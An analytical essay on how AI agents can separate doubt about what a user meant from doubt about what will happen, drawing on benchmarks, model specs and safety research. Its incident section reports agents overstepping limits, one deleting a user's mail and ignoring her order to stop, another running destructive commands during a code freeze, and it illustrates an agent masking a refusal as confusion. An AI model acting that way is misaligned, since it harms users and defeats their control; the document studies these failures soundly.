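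The Bayesian can reply that the joint distribution should cover everything, including what the user would say and what the disk test would show. This objection succeeds, because such a distribution contains all the agent needs to choose whom or what to consult. But whoever writes it down has to specify that the user's answer depends on what the user meant and that the test result depends on the condition of the disk. In the table of four situations, the user's answer identifies the row and the disk test identifies the column. The single distribution therefore still keeps the two doubts separate.

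The value of consulting a source depends on the information it has, which doesn't always match the distinction between uncertainty about what was meant and uncertainty about what will happen. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark, Ask2Decide, in which an agent has to make a plan using a brief and some records, while a human operator has notes on the day's conditions containing facts that only the operator has. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could be without each of these facts, and the benchmark includes control facts that make no difference to the plan. A good agent asks the operator only about the facts that matter.

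Checks also take more forms than a single test with a result. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, distinguish acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence the agent already has, and probing a system to see how it responds. For the disk, these could mean downloading the manufacturer's failure statistics, plotting the logged errors by day, and reading a few files to see whether the disk slows down. Plotting the errors may show that most of them happened since Thursday, even though it adds no new data. Someone who specifies the joint probability has to think of such steps before their value can be calculated.

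The calculation works even when the user hasn't decided what they want. In the choice between the colleague's house and the basement, the agent might think the user is equally likely to consider losing the files twice or ten times as bad as letting the colleague read them. If exposure counts as a harm of 10, loss counts as 20 or 100. The colleague's house, with a 1% chance of loss and a 20% chance of exposure, has an average harm of 2.6. The basement, with a 6% chance of loss, has an average harm of 3.6. If the user decides first, the agent uses the basement when the ratio is two, for an average harm of 1.2, and the colleague's house when it is ten, for an average harm of 3. The overall average falls from 2.6 to 2.1, so asking is worth 0.5.

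## Questions put to the wrong source

A question or a check helps only if its source can answer it. An agent can notice that it is unsure, investigate, and still learn nothing because it asks the user about the disk or searches the files to find out what the user wants. In the archive example, an agent could make this kind of mistake in four ways.

### Four errors

The agent could ask the user for a forecast: "Will the old disk last until Monday?" The user replies, "It should do, it always has." Most people would probably say the same about a dying disk as about a sound one. Suppose the disk has a 20% chance of failing by Monday, and users say "it should do" about 95% of disks that will survive and 90% of disks that will fail. After hearing this answer, the agent should put the chance of failure at

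(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19

so it has learned almost nothing. Even the imperfect disk test considered earlier would lower the figure to about 5% if the disk passed. An agent that trusted the user's reassurance as much as a passed test would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

Customer-service agents make a milder version of this mistake when they ask customers about present facts that they could look up themselves. Li and colleagues found 645 steps in their service records where an agent did this, for example by asking for an order detail. The customer then has to find the information and may get it wrong.

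The agent could also ask again about a wish that was already clear. Suppose the user has said, "Just don't lose it. I don't mind who reads it." The agent then finds errors in the disk's log, becomes less sure of its plan and writes, "Can I confirm that you want me to avoid losing the files?" The user can only repeat the first answer, which gives the agent no information about the disk. The extra message may also make the user pay less attention to the next one, which could be important. Some users might even think the repeated question means their first answer was wrong, and change it.

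The opposite mistake is to look elsewhere for a preference that only the user knows. The agent might report, "I found a 2021 storage policy that defines 'safe' as backed up off site, so I've uploaded the archive." The policy shows how somebody once used the word, but is poor evidence of what this user was worried about on Friday.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) builds this trap into a purchasing task. The agent must choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that can deliver in time, but the person who assigned the task hasn't said how long delivery may take. The agent can ask, or it can search and receive six documents. These include the real limit only if the search succeeds, and the rest are decoys, such as old versions, drafts and the requirements of other purchases. A search that returned nothing would be less dangerous, because the agent would know it still had to ask.

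Some agents neither search nor ask when a request is missing details. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents abstain from acting when they should, cites an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent the missing details.

Finally, the agent could treat an answer about what the user wants as evidence that its plan will work. It writes, "I'll copy everything to the second disk tonight. Is that all right?" The user replies, "Perfect, thanks", and the agent stops looking for problems. But the user has only said that the plan suits them, and hasn't checked the second disk, which may be too small. In one of the records that Li and colleagues classified, an airline agent calculated $255 when the airline's system gave $305, and a customer's approval would not have corrected the error.

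An agent should still get approval before wiping somebody's disk, but approval doesn't test what the action will do. Li and colleagues tried SABER, another team's method, which asks for the user's consent before any action that changes something. Agents using it completed 20.87% of customer-service tasks, compared with 17.40% for agents with no help. SABER also makes the agent reflect on its actions and tidies up the conversation history, so this small gain may not come from asking for consent.

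### One score for two doubts

An agent that records its confidence as a single number will find these errors hard to avoid, because a low number could mean either that the request is vague or that the task is difficult. Matsnev points out that the agent may also pick one reading of a vague request, report high confidence in carrying it out, and fail without warning.

Matsnev's remedy is to have the agent write down two scores at every step. The first rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means only one interpretation is possible, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one detail, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and rates how confident it is that the action will help, given its current understanding of the task. If the first score is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask for clarification instead of acting. The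 method needs no training or access to a model's internal probabilities, so it works with commercial models.

Matsnev tested it on five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from the ALFWorld household simulation and from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Matsnev made half of them vague by deleting details such as a colour or a destination. An agent that asked about a vague task received the full version and continued. Matsnev compared it with two methods that use a single confidence score, one in which the agent can see its earlier scores and one in which it can't.

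The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the tasks an agent asked about that were vague) with recall (the share of the vague tasks that it asked about). On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.39 for agents that forgot their scores, 0.50 for those that remembered them and 0.68 for those with two scores, which was 73% and 36% higher than the other two averages. In the shop, the averages were 0.18, 0.21 and 0.46, in the same order. The two-score method had the highest F1 with all five models in the shop and with four of the five in the household.

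These are large improvements, but F1 is generous to agents that ask too much. If half the tasks are vague, an agent that asks every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

which almost equals the two-score average in the household and easily beats the one in the shop. Accuracy is a harder test, because always asking would score only 50%. The two-score agents averaged 68% in the household, against 58% and 63% for the single-score methods. In the shop they averaged only 49%, though the single-score methods did much worse, at 32% and 29%. GPT-5.1 did especially badly there. With two scores, it asked about only a tenth of the vague requests, and nearly three-quarters of the requests it did ask about were complete.

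Matsnev also checked whether the confidence score could still predict when an attempt would fail, which is its usual purpose. The two-score method did about as well as the others. The geometric mean of all the confidence scores from an attempt predicted failures in the household extremely well, but this result was misleading. Replacing every score with a random number also predicted failures extremely well, because failed attempts took more steps and the combined score fell as the number of steps rose.

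Agents completed fewer tasks with two scores than with the simplest single-score method, averaging 27.0% rather than 28.6% across all models and five sets of tasks. Matsnev read some of the extra failures and found that agents reasoned at length about whether the request was vague and then only briefly about the action. For GPT-5.1, completion fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of eleven real websites. The vagueness was also artificial, because the missing detail always mattered in Matsnev's tasks, whereas somebody who leaves out the colour of a shirt may not care about it.

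The method is also limited because a high vagueness score makes the agent ask the user, but low confidence in an action doesn't make it check. Like REVOIR, it can help an agent decide when to ask the user about "safe", but not when to test the disk.

### Asking, checking or acting

PROUR, a program by Li and colleagues, responds differently to each kind of uncertainty. If its guesses about the goal disagree by more than 0.25 over what to do next, it asks the user. If they don't, but the average spread remaining within the guesses is above 0.20, it checks the world. Otherwise it acts. They chose these thresholds for one model, and another model needed different ones.

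Suppose the agent has two equally likely guesses about the archive. If the user meant "do not lose it", the agent would copy the files with probability 0.9 and leave them with probability 0.1. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", it would certainly leave them. With natural logarithms, the total entropy is 0.69, which splits into

0.53 (disagreement) + 0.16 (remaining spread)

so the program asks the user. If the user says "do not lose it", both guesses now lead to the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreement falls to 0, but the remaining spread rises to 0.33, so the program checks the disk. If the check raises the probability of copying to 0.99, the spread falls to about 0.06 and the agent acts.

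A small language model writes both the questions and the checks. Training rewarded a question to the user if the reply made the user's true goal look more likely, and a check if its result made the correct next action look more likely. The checks can look things up but cannot change anything. This is easier to guarantee in an airline's database than on an old disk that may fail while the agent reads it.

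Li and colleagues tested the program on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They also ran versions that could only ask or only check.

| Share of tasks completed | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither asking nor checking** | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% |
| **Checking only** | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% |
| **Asking only** | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% |
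| **Asking and checking** | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% |

The agent that could do both had the highest average and needed about 21 steps, compared with about 29 for the agent with no help. In retail, the agent that could only check did slightly worse than the one with no help. This fits the third error, since an agent can look up every order a customer has made without learning which one they want to return.

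Asking alone also did better on average than checking alone, even though nearly nine-tenths of the gaps Li and colleagues counted were about the world. The number of gaps of each kind is therefore a poor guide to how much that kind matters. A misunderstanding at the start of a conversation can make every later step useless, however carefully the agent checks its facts.

This is good evidence that both remedies help, but weaker evidence about how much better the combination is. With only 165 tasks, the three-point lead over asking alone could be partly luck. The agent was also a small model, Qwen3-8B, which failed most tasks in every version. The full program also helped a stronger agent, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 37.12% to 48.20%, but Li and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. Their second benchmark, τ³-bench, belongs to the same family as the first.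 The combination again did best there, at 29.00%, but checking alone (26.27%) beat asking alone (24.83%).

Asking does not automatically help either, even when the question is polite and well written. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes training a model that could only put questions to the user. Rewarding it for questions that another language model rated highly lowered success on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. Rewarding it for questions whose answers revealed more about the user's goal raised success to 17.3%.

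### How seldom models ask

The four errors all involve an agent trying to find something out, but agents often don't try. *AgentAbstain* cites a study called ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, especially in longer conversations.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines a simple case of uncertainty about meaning, in which an AI model has to work out which object a person is referring to. The person can see a target pattern and tells the model which puzzle pieces to place and where. The model can see 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. If the person says "the pink spiral piece" and there are two of them, the model has good reason to ask which one.

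In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece only 53% of the time. Yet when Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. These are older models, and newer ones may ask more often.

GPT-4.1 could express some of its doubt when asked. When it had to assign probabilities to the available pieces, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%, close to its actual success rate, while its internal probabilities for its actions averaged 97%. All three models also expressed more doubt when the instructions were vaguer.

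Adding pieces that resembled the right one, however, raised the error rate from 19% to 50% while barely changing the model's stated doubt. The model often moved most of its belief to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A program like PROUR would probably not ask a question in such a case, because it can only measure disagreement that the model expresses.

Poelitz and colleagues then tested how well the person's approval indicates that a move is correct. They showed recorded games to 210 people, who took the instructor's point of view and decided whether to accept each move. People who saw only the model's original messages accepted 79% of the correct moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance carried almost no information about whether the model had chosen the right piece. We would expect this from the fourth error, because the participants knew which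 piece the instructor wanted but couldn't see which one was on the board.

With better messages, acceptance was a much better sign that a move was correct. When the message described the piece the model had actually placed, people accepted 57% of the wrong moves. The researchers knew which moves were wrong, and when they also added words of doubt to the messages for about half of them, that figure fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the correct moves. When the researchers instead used the model's own stated doubt to choose where to add those words, people accepted 50% of the wrong moves and only 60% of the correct ones.

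An agent backing up an archive can help the user catch its mistakes, even when it doesn't know where they are, by reporting exactly what it did. The message "Done, the archive is safe" gives the user nothing to object to. If the agent instead writes "I've copied the folder called Interviews to the second disk", the user may notice that the transcripts were in a different folder.

### More detail as the answer to everything

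People in organisations also tend to give different doubts the same response. In *The Art of Action* (2011), the military historian and management writer Stephen Bungay describes three gaps that open up when an organisation tries to carry out a plan. The podcast page *traction heroes ep 29 delusion* (2026) quotes his definitions:

- The knowledge gap is the difference between what we would like to know and what we know.
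- The alignment gap is the difference between what we would like people to do and what they do.
- The effects gap is the difference between what we hope our actions will achieve and what they achieve.

Bungay says managers react to a lack of knowledge by demanding more detailed information, to poor alignment by giving more detailed instructions, and to disappointing effects by imposing more detailed controls. He thinks all three reactions make matters worse. Cranfield University's *Book Review* quotes his explanation that real uncertainties produce a general feeling of uncertainty that people dislike and try to remove, so "each gap provokes a common response". Matsnev's complaint about single confidence scores is similar, since an agent with only one number for its doubt has little basis for choosing between responses.

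Bungay's gaps match the two doubts only roughly. The alignment gap includes subordinates who understand an order but ignore it, and the knowledge and effects gaps both concern doubt about outcome. His pattern still appears in the archive example, where a user who comes back on Monday to a dead disk might write three pages explaining what "safe" means. If the agent already understood the word, those pages would not make the next old disk any less likely to fail.

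Bungay takes his alternative from the Prussian army of Helmuth von Moltke. *Closing Implementation Gaps*, in strategy+business, explains that commanders should give no order more detailed than their knowledge of the situation allows. They should make their intent as clear as possible and let subordinates decide how to achieve it and adapt to surprises. For the user, this would mean explaining what they are afraid of and letting the agent choose the disk.

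The evidence for this approach is mainly military history and business examples, not measurements. The strategy+business reviewer admired the book but found it less clear how the method works in management, and suspected that staff would need training as rigorous as the German General Staff's. An AI agent would similarly need to be good at forecasting before a user could sensibly leave so much to it.

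### When the principal knows the world better

A critic could object that this account seems to treat the user as an authority only on their own wishes and to assume that the agent knows more about everything else. But the user may know that the cleaners unplug things on Saturdays, which the agent couldn't learn from any log.

The evidence supports this objection. *From Questions to Decisions* reports that four leading models produced unworkable first plans in 58% to 98% of tasks when the tasks lacked information that a human operator could supply, and in 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. An agent that never asked people about the world would do very badly at such work.

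The agent should therefore ask whoever has the information. The type of doubt determines what the agent needs to learn, and the agent then has to work out who or what can provide it. The first of the four errors is a mistake only because the user has no special knowledge of whether the disk will last. If the user repairs disks for a living, asking them for a forecast is sensible.

With most users, the agent should ask for observations and make the forecast itself. "Have you ever dropped this disk?" is a better question than "Will it last?" because the agent can combine the answer with the error log and the failure rates of similar disks. If the user says only that the disk will last, the agent can't tell whether the user has noticed something useful or is just being optimistic.

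Records can sometimes show what the user wants. A note from the user that reads "never upload the interviews" can make a question unnecessary. Searching for a preference is a mistake only when the records don't show what the user wants, as with the old storage policy.

Some developers already write the rule into their products. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a set of instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tells the agent to explore first when it lacks a "discoverable fact", such as where a piece of code is, and to ask early when it doesn't know the user's preference. The instructions say "Never ask questions you can answer from your environment", but they let the agent ask about a fact if its search turns up several plausible candidates, or if it finds nothing and still needs a missing detail. When it asks, the agent should list the candidates and recommend one.

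To follow the rule, an agent has to know who knows what, and people are often wrong about this. In *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, Samuels (2014) uses Bungay's gaps to compare styles of military command, and argues that commanders and subordinates easily misjudge their own and each other's knowledge of the local situation. An army that regards war as predictable expects its commanders to know best, so it gives detailed orders and may not notice when the people on the spot know more. The user and the agent could misjudge each other in the same way. The user may assume the agent can see whether the door is locked, while the agent assumes the user checked the blue disk before recommending it. The agent can prevent some of this by mentioning what it cannot see.

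Even the right person may leave out the important fact. *From Questions to Decisions* collected 79 sessions with 19 people and found that after an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of simulated users' replies. PROUR's results also come from simulated users, which is a reason for caution about them. The human omissions are also a reason not to rely on asking "Does this plan look all right?" A user who answers "Yes, but finish before eight" may not have thought about the blue disk, so the agent should ask directly, "Has anything happened to the blue disk that I wouldn't find in its log?"

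## The wrong kind of caution

An agent often has to act before it resolves every doubt, for example because the user is on a plane or a full disk test would take too long. It can still take precautions to limit the damage if it is wrong. But a precaution against misreading the user may not help if the disk fails, and some precautions against disk failure increase the damage from a misreading.

| Precaution | If the agent has misread the instruction | If the agent has misjudged what will happen |
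|---|---|---|
| **Show the user a draft** | The user can correct the plan before it takes effect. | The user may have no way of seeing the flaw. |
| **Wait** | This helps if the user will reply in time. | The disk may fail in the meantime. |
| **Test the plan first** | A successful test upload doesn't show that the user wants an upload. | The test can reveal the problem while little is at stake. |
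| **Work in stages** | This helps only if the user sees each stage. | A failure costs one stage instead of everything. |
| **Keep a margin, such as an extra copy** | The extra copy may be just what the user wanted to avoid. | One failure no longer loses the files. |

### When the meaning is in doubt

The most useful precaution against misreading someone is to find an action that is acceptable on every plausible reading. In the earlier calculation, the agent could only leave the archive on the old disk or move it to an outside store. Leaving it scored 90 on average, and asking the user first raised the average to 95.

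Suppose the agent can also make an encrypted copy on a second disk in the same locked room. If the user meant "do not lose it", this scores 97. If the user meant "let nobody outside see it", it scores 99, because a second disk is one more thing to steal. With both readings equally likely, the average is

0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 99 = 98

which is better than asking and then choosing between the original two options. A question would still help a little, since the agent could leave the archive alone after hearing "let nobody outside see it" and score 100. The average would then be 98.5, so the question is worth 0.5 instead of 5. An agent that looks for a third option may therefore have much less reason to interrupt the user.

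However, the 97 is a forecast. If the second disk is as old as the first, the score on that reading might be only 85, which would lower the average to 92. The agent should then ask after all, if the user can answer quickly.

When no action fits every interpretation of a request, the agent can show the user a draft. In an example from the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists what it intends to do, including its assumptions that the user prefers non-stop flights and will accept a budget of $4,000. The user may never have thought to mention a budget, but can easily object to the proposed one.

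A draft works only if it includes the detail on which the readings differ. "I'll make a backup tonight" would sound fine both to a user worried about losing the interviews and to one worried about privacy, but the second user would quickly object to "I'll upload the interviews to an outside storage company tonight."

### When the outcome is in doubt

If the agent knows what the user wants but not whether its plan will work, it can test the plan on something unimportant, for example by copying one spare file and comparing it with the original. OpenAI's 2025 edition recommends successful dry runs and backups before any step the assistant can't undo. The agent can also leave a margin, such as finishing the copy on Friday night when Sunday would do.

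Working in stages helps most when the agent chooses the order well. Suppose the archive has ten equal parts, and reading each part has a 1% chance of killing the disk before that part is copied. One part contains the interviews, which nobody can replace. If the agent copies them first, it has a 1% chance of losing them. If it copies them last, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The agent has to know which files matter most to the user, so even this precaution against a bad outcome depends partly on what the user wants.

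During the copying, the agent should watch the error log and stop if the errors multiply. Afterwards it should state the remaining risk, because a user who reads "Your archive is safe" will probably take no further precautions. If the agent instead writes "There is still about a 3% chance of losing both disks", the user may ask a friend with a spare disk to visit the building.

### Precautions that backfire

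Extra copies are the standard protection against disk failure. Suppose each copy independently has a 10% chance of failing by Monday and a 5% chance of reaching a stranger. With n copies, the chance of losing the archive is 0.1ⁿ and the chance that a stranger sees it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of losing everything | Chance that a stranger sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 5% |
| **2** | 1% | 9.75% |
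| **3** | 0.1% | 14.3% |

An agent that raises its estimate of the chance of disk failure, and responds by making more copies, nearly triples the risk of exposure for a user who cares about privacy. Encryption reduces this risk, but somebody has to keep the key, and losing it makes every encrypted copy useless.

A refusal can also be the wrong precaution. Suppose the user writes, "Put the interviews in the team's shared folder." The agent understands the request but thinks too many people can open the folder. It replies, "I'm not sure what you'd like me to do. Could you clarify?" The user rewrites the request more clearly and gets the same reply. Because the agent has presented a worry about what will happen as confusion about the wording, the user doesn't know to tell it that the folder now has a password. The agent should have written, "About forty people can open that folder. Shall I go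 ahead?"

Agents can also carry their confidence about a wish over to the plan for achieving it. If an agent is 99% sure that the user meant "do not lose it" and thinks its plan has a 70% chance of working on that reading, then the chance that it has read the user correctly and the plan works is

0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 69%

An agent that says it is "almost certain" has reported the wrong probability. Asking the user another question about what they meant could raise the chance of success to 70% at most. Improving the plan until it works 90% of the time would raise it to about 89%.

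### "Do the reversible thing"

A popular piece of advice is that, when in doubt, you should choose an action you can undo. This seems to remove the need to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If the agent misread the user, it can undo the action once the user complains, and if it misjudged the disk, it can go back and try something else.

But the agent can't tell what it can undo without settling some of the same doubts. Suppose it uploads the archive on Friday and deletes the online copy on Monday.

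| | "Do not lose it" | "Let nobody outside see it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Upload now, delete the copy on Monday** | Reversible. | Irreversible once a stranger has read an interview. |
| **Leave the archive on the old disk** | Irreversible once the disk fails. | Reversible. The agent can still move the files later, and if the disk fails, nobody can read them. |

Whether the upload is harmless or does permanent harm depends on which reading of the instruction is right. The same is true of leaving the disk alone. That seems like the most reversible choice because the agent can copy the files tomorrow, but it can't if the disk fails tonight.

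More carefully defined, an action is reversible if the agent could later return to a situation as good as the original in every respect the principal cares about. The agent has to know what the principal meant to identify those respects, and it needs a forecast to tell whether it could return. The advice is still useful to an agent that has both, but it can't replace them.

The agent also has to predict whether its way of undoing an action will work. Moving a file seems reversible because somebody can move it back, and deleting a file seems reversible if there is a backup. Many people learn only after a loss that nobody had ever tried restoring from the backup.

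OpenAI's 2025 edition contains a better version of the advice. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". Because these are expected costs, the agent has to weigh how likely each permanent harm is and how bad it would be. If the disk were nearly dead and the interviews only slightly sensitive, the agent could make the upload even though it might not be able to undo it.

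The same edition requires every task to have a time limit, after which the assistant stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope. This is a sensible precaution against an agent that has misunderstood its job and would otherwise keep working all week. But it could be a bad precaution for the archive, because if the limit expires on Monday morning and the user's train is late, nobody will be watching the disk.

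### Accidents with clear instructions

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files out of a folder. A Mashable report in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* calls this a simple request. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent failed to create the new folder but proceeded as if it existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to recover them reportedly failed.

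A likely explanation is that if the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name instead. The first move then only renames a file, but each later move overwrites the previous file, so only the last one is left. If this is what happened, the agent could have found the problem before losing anything by checking the result of the first move.

Gupta's wish was clear, but the agent misinterpreted the computer's response to its own command and did not question whether the disk was in the state it assumed. The database's headline attributes the loss to "misinterpreting command sequence", which could suggest that the agent misunderstood Gupta. A developer who read only the headline might train the agent to ask users more questions, but Gupta could only have confirmed that he wanted his files moved.

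An accident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, is harder to classify. In February 2026 she connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction from its working memory as it compressed all that mail. It started deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

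At that point the agent was wrong about what Yue wanted, although it may never have misread her instruction. The interpreter could have corrected it by repeating the instruction. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. That answer is weak evidence that the rule was still in its memory when it started deleting, because her question had just reminded it.

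Yue also had reason to doubt the outcome. Her precise instruction was a good precaution against being misunderstood, but clearer wording would not have helped if the agent lost the instruction. Allowing the agent to read mail but not delete any would have protected her mail whether the agent lost the rule, misread it or ignored it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The successful weeks on the test inbox were real evidence, but that inbox was smaller, and the agent may never have had to compress anything there.

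The AI Incident Database compares Gupta's case to one in which a coding agent from Replit reportedly ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze and lost production data. A code freeze is a very clear instruction to change nothing.

None of these agents seems to have lost data because its instruction was ambiguous. That doesn't show that misreadings are rare or harmless, because they may go unreported. Failed commands produce error messages and users who lose files have reason to complain, but a user whose agent booked the wrong evening flight may just rebook it and tell no one. According to SmarterArticles, agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs in an October 2026 study at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. That figure doesn't show how common misreadings are either, since an agent can exceed its authority because it misunderstood a limit, forgot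 it or decided to ignore it.

### One alarm for both doubts

Researchers have long wanted AI systems to detect when they can't handle a situation and ask a human for help. Several early designs used the same signal for every kind of uncertainty.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues described one version, inductive ambiguity identification, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a list of open research problems. They wanted a system that detects when its training data don't determine how to classify a new case and notifies its operators.

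Suppose people have trained a system on storage arrangements that they labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Every safe example was backed up and locked away, and every unsafe one was neither. The system is then given an archive that is backed up but open to anyone. One rule that fits the training data classifies this arrangement as safe, and another classifies it as unsafe, so the system should alert its operators, who can resolve the doubt by explaining what they meant by the label.

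Now suppose the operators have labelled disks by whether they survived the following month, and the system meets a new model of disk. Again, several rules fit the examples but disagree about the new case, so the system raises the same alarm. This time the operators may have no more information than the system does. "Ambiguity" here means several rules fit the examples, which can happen either because a label's meaning is unclear or because a disk's future is.

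Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical treatment of a cautious agent in 2020, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has a large collection of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any action. The agent then works roughly as follows:

1. It ranks the models by how probable they are, given everything it has seen so far.
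2. It keeps the most probable ones until their total probability passes a threshold β.
3. It judges each plan by the kept model in which that plan does worst.
4. It prefers the plan whose worst case is best, but sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, usually a human, when the mentor looks likely to do better.

If M is the set of kept models and V(π, ν) is the value of plan π in model ν, the agent chooses the π that maximises

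min V(π, ν) over all ν in M

Raising β keeps more models in the set, so the agent considers stranger possibilities and becomes more pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter proved that an agent that is pessimistic enough will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, so designers don't have to list the disasters in advance. In the long run the agent also does at least as well as its mentor, while handing control to the mentor less and less often. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and no real computer could run this idealised agent in full.

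In the archive example, the agent's pessimism leads to a sensible choice under both kinds of uncertainty. When the user's meaning is unclear, moving the files scores 0 in the worst case and leaving them scores 80, so the agent leaves them. When the user has said "do not lose it" and the models' predictions differ on whether the disk will fail, leaving the files scores 0 in the worst case and moving them scores 90, so the agent moves them.

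Deferring to the mentor distinguishes less well between the two kinds of uncertainty. Each model predicts both rewards and events, so the same set includes models that disagree about what the mentor values and models that disagree about the disk. Either disagreement can lead the agent to defer. A mentor who is also the user can choose well when the doubt is about privacy, but may choose no better than the agent when it is about the disk, as in the off-switch example where the person couldn't see the relevant fact. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee that the agent will do as well as the mentor still holds, but that is a low standard if the mentor is guessing.

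In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied how often such an agent has to ask. They proved that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate forever is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, though, the agent can ask less and less often and still become nearly as safe as the mentor. This result also relies on a mentor who knows what to do. The recent programs that score vagueness separately from confidence, or choose between asking and checking, address the case where the mentor doesn't know what to do.

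A designer could still defend using a single alarm for both kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues' program made many mistakes in choosing between asking, checking and acting, so an agent that relies on telling the two kinds apart will often choose the wrong remedy. And if an agent is about to wipe a disk and something seems wrong, it doesn't need to know which kind of uncertainty it has before it stops.

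That is a good argument for using one alarm to decide when to stop, but a weaker one for using one response afterwards. An agent that has stopped still has to decide whether to write to the user, read the error log or do both, and the disk may not last while it waits for a reply that can't help. If the agent can't tell whether it is unsure what the user meant or what will happen, it can send the user the evidence along with its question. A message such as "The log shows 300 new errors, and the only free space is on an outside server" lets the user respond to either problem.

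### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec put misunderstanding a task and making mistakes in carrying it out under separate headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 edition puts both in a single category, "failures originating with GPT". He would have preferred to keep the distinction, and the accidents above support him, since Gupta's agent would have needed a different fix if it had misunderstood the request.

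Some of the distinction remains elsewhere in the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm as two of the new edition's five core values. The second includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. An agent could therefore be faithful to what somebody meant and still fall short by forecasting badly.

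The rule about asking is less precise. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In the example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

The agent is clearly right to stop in this example. The user still wants to pay the company that sent the bill, but it is uncertain whether the new account belongs to that company or to a thief. If the agent asks, "Do you still want me to pay this?", the user will probably say yes. It would do better to ask whether the company has told the user about a new account, or to suggest calling the company on a number from an old bill. Under the rule, the agent pauses but still has to work out what it needs to learn.

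OpenAI is more careful about predicting what users will decide. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". This separates predicting what someone will decide from reporting what they meant, as the agent needed to do when the fire inspector arrived.

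The new edition also lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which they could not do before. That is reasonable for side effects on the user's own files, since the user may accept the risk of losing them. It is harder to justify for side effects on the people in the interviews, though the model should still consider those people under OpenAI's other values.

In the version of *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith make a similar division without naming it. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to assume too much about what users "really" want. On long tasks, they say, waiting for a human can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. They think pausing for human confirmation is most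 likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

So an agent asks what the user meant when an instruction is ambiguous, and pauses when an action might do damage. In both cases it still messages a person, and neither company's confirmation rule would have been enough for Gupta. Moving files doesn't look destructive, so his agent might not have paused. If it had asked him to confirm the moves, he would have had good reason to agree, because he had asked for them and didn't know that the folder was missing.
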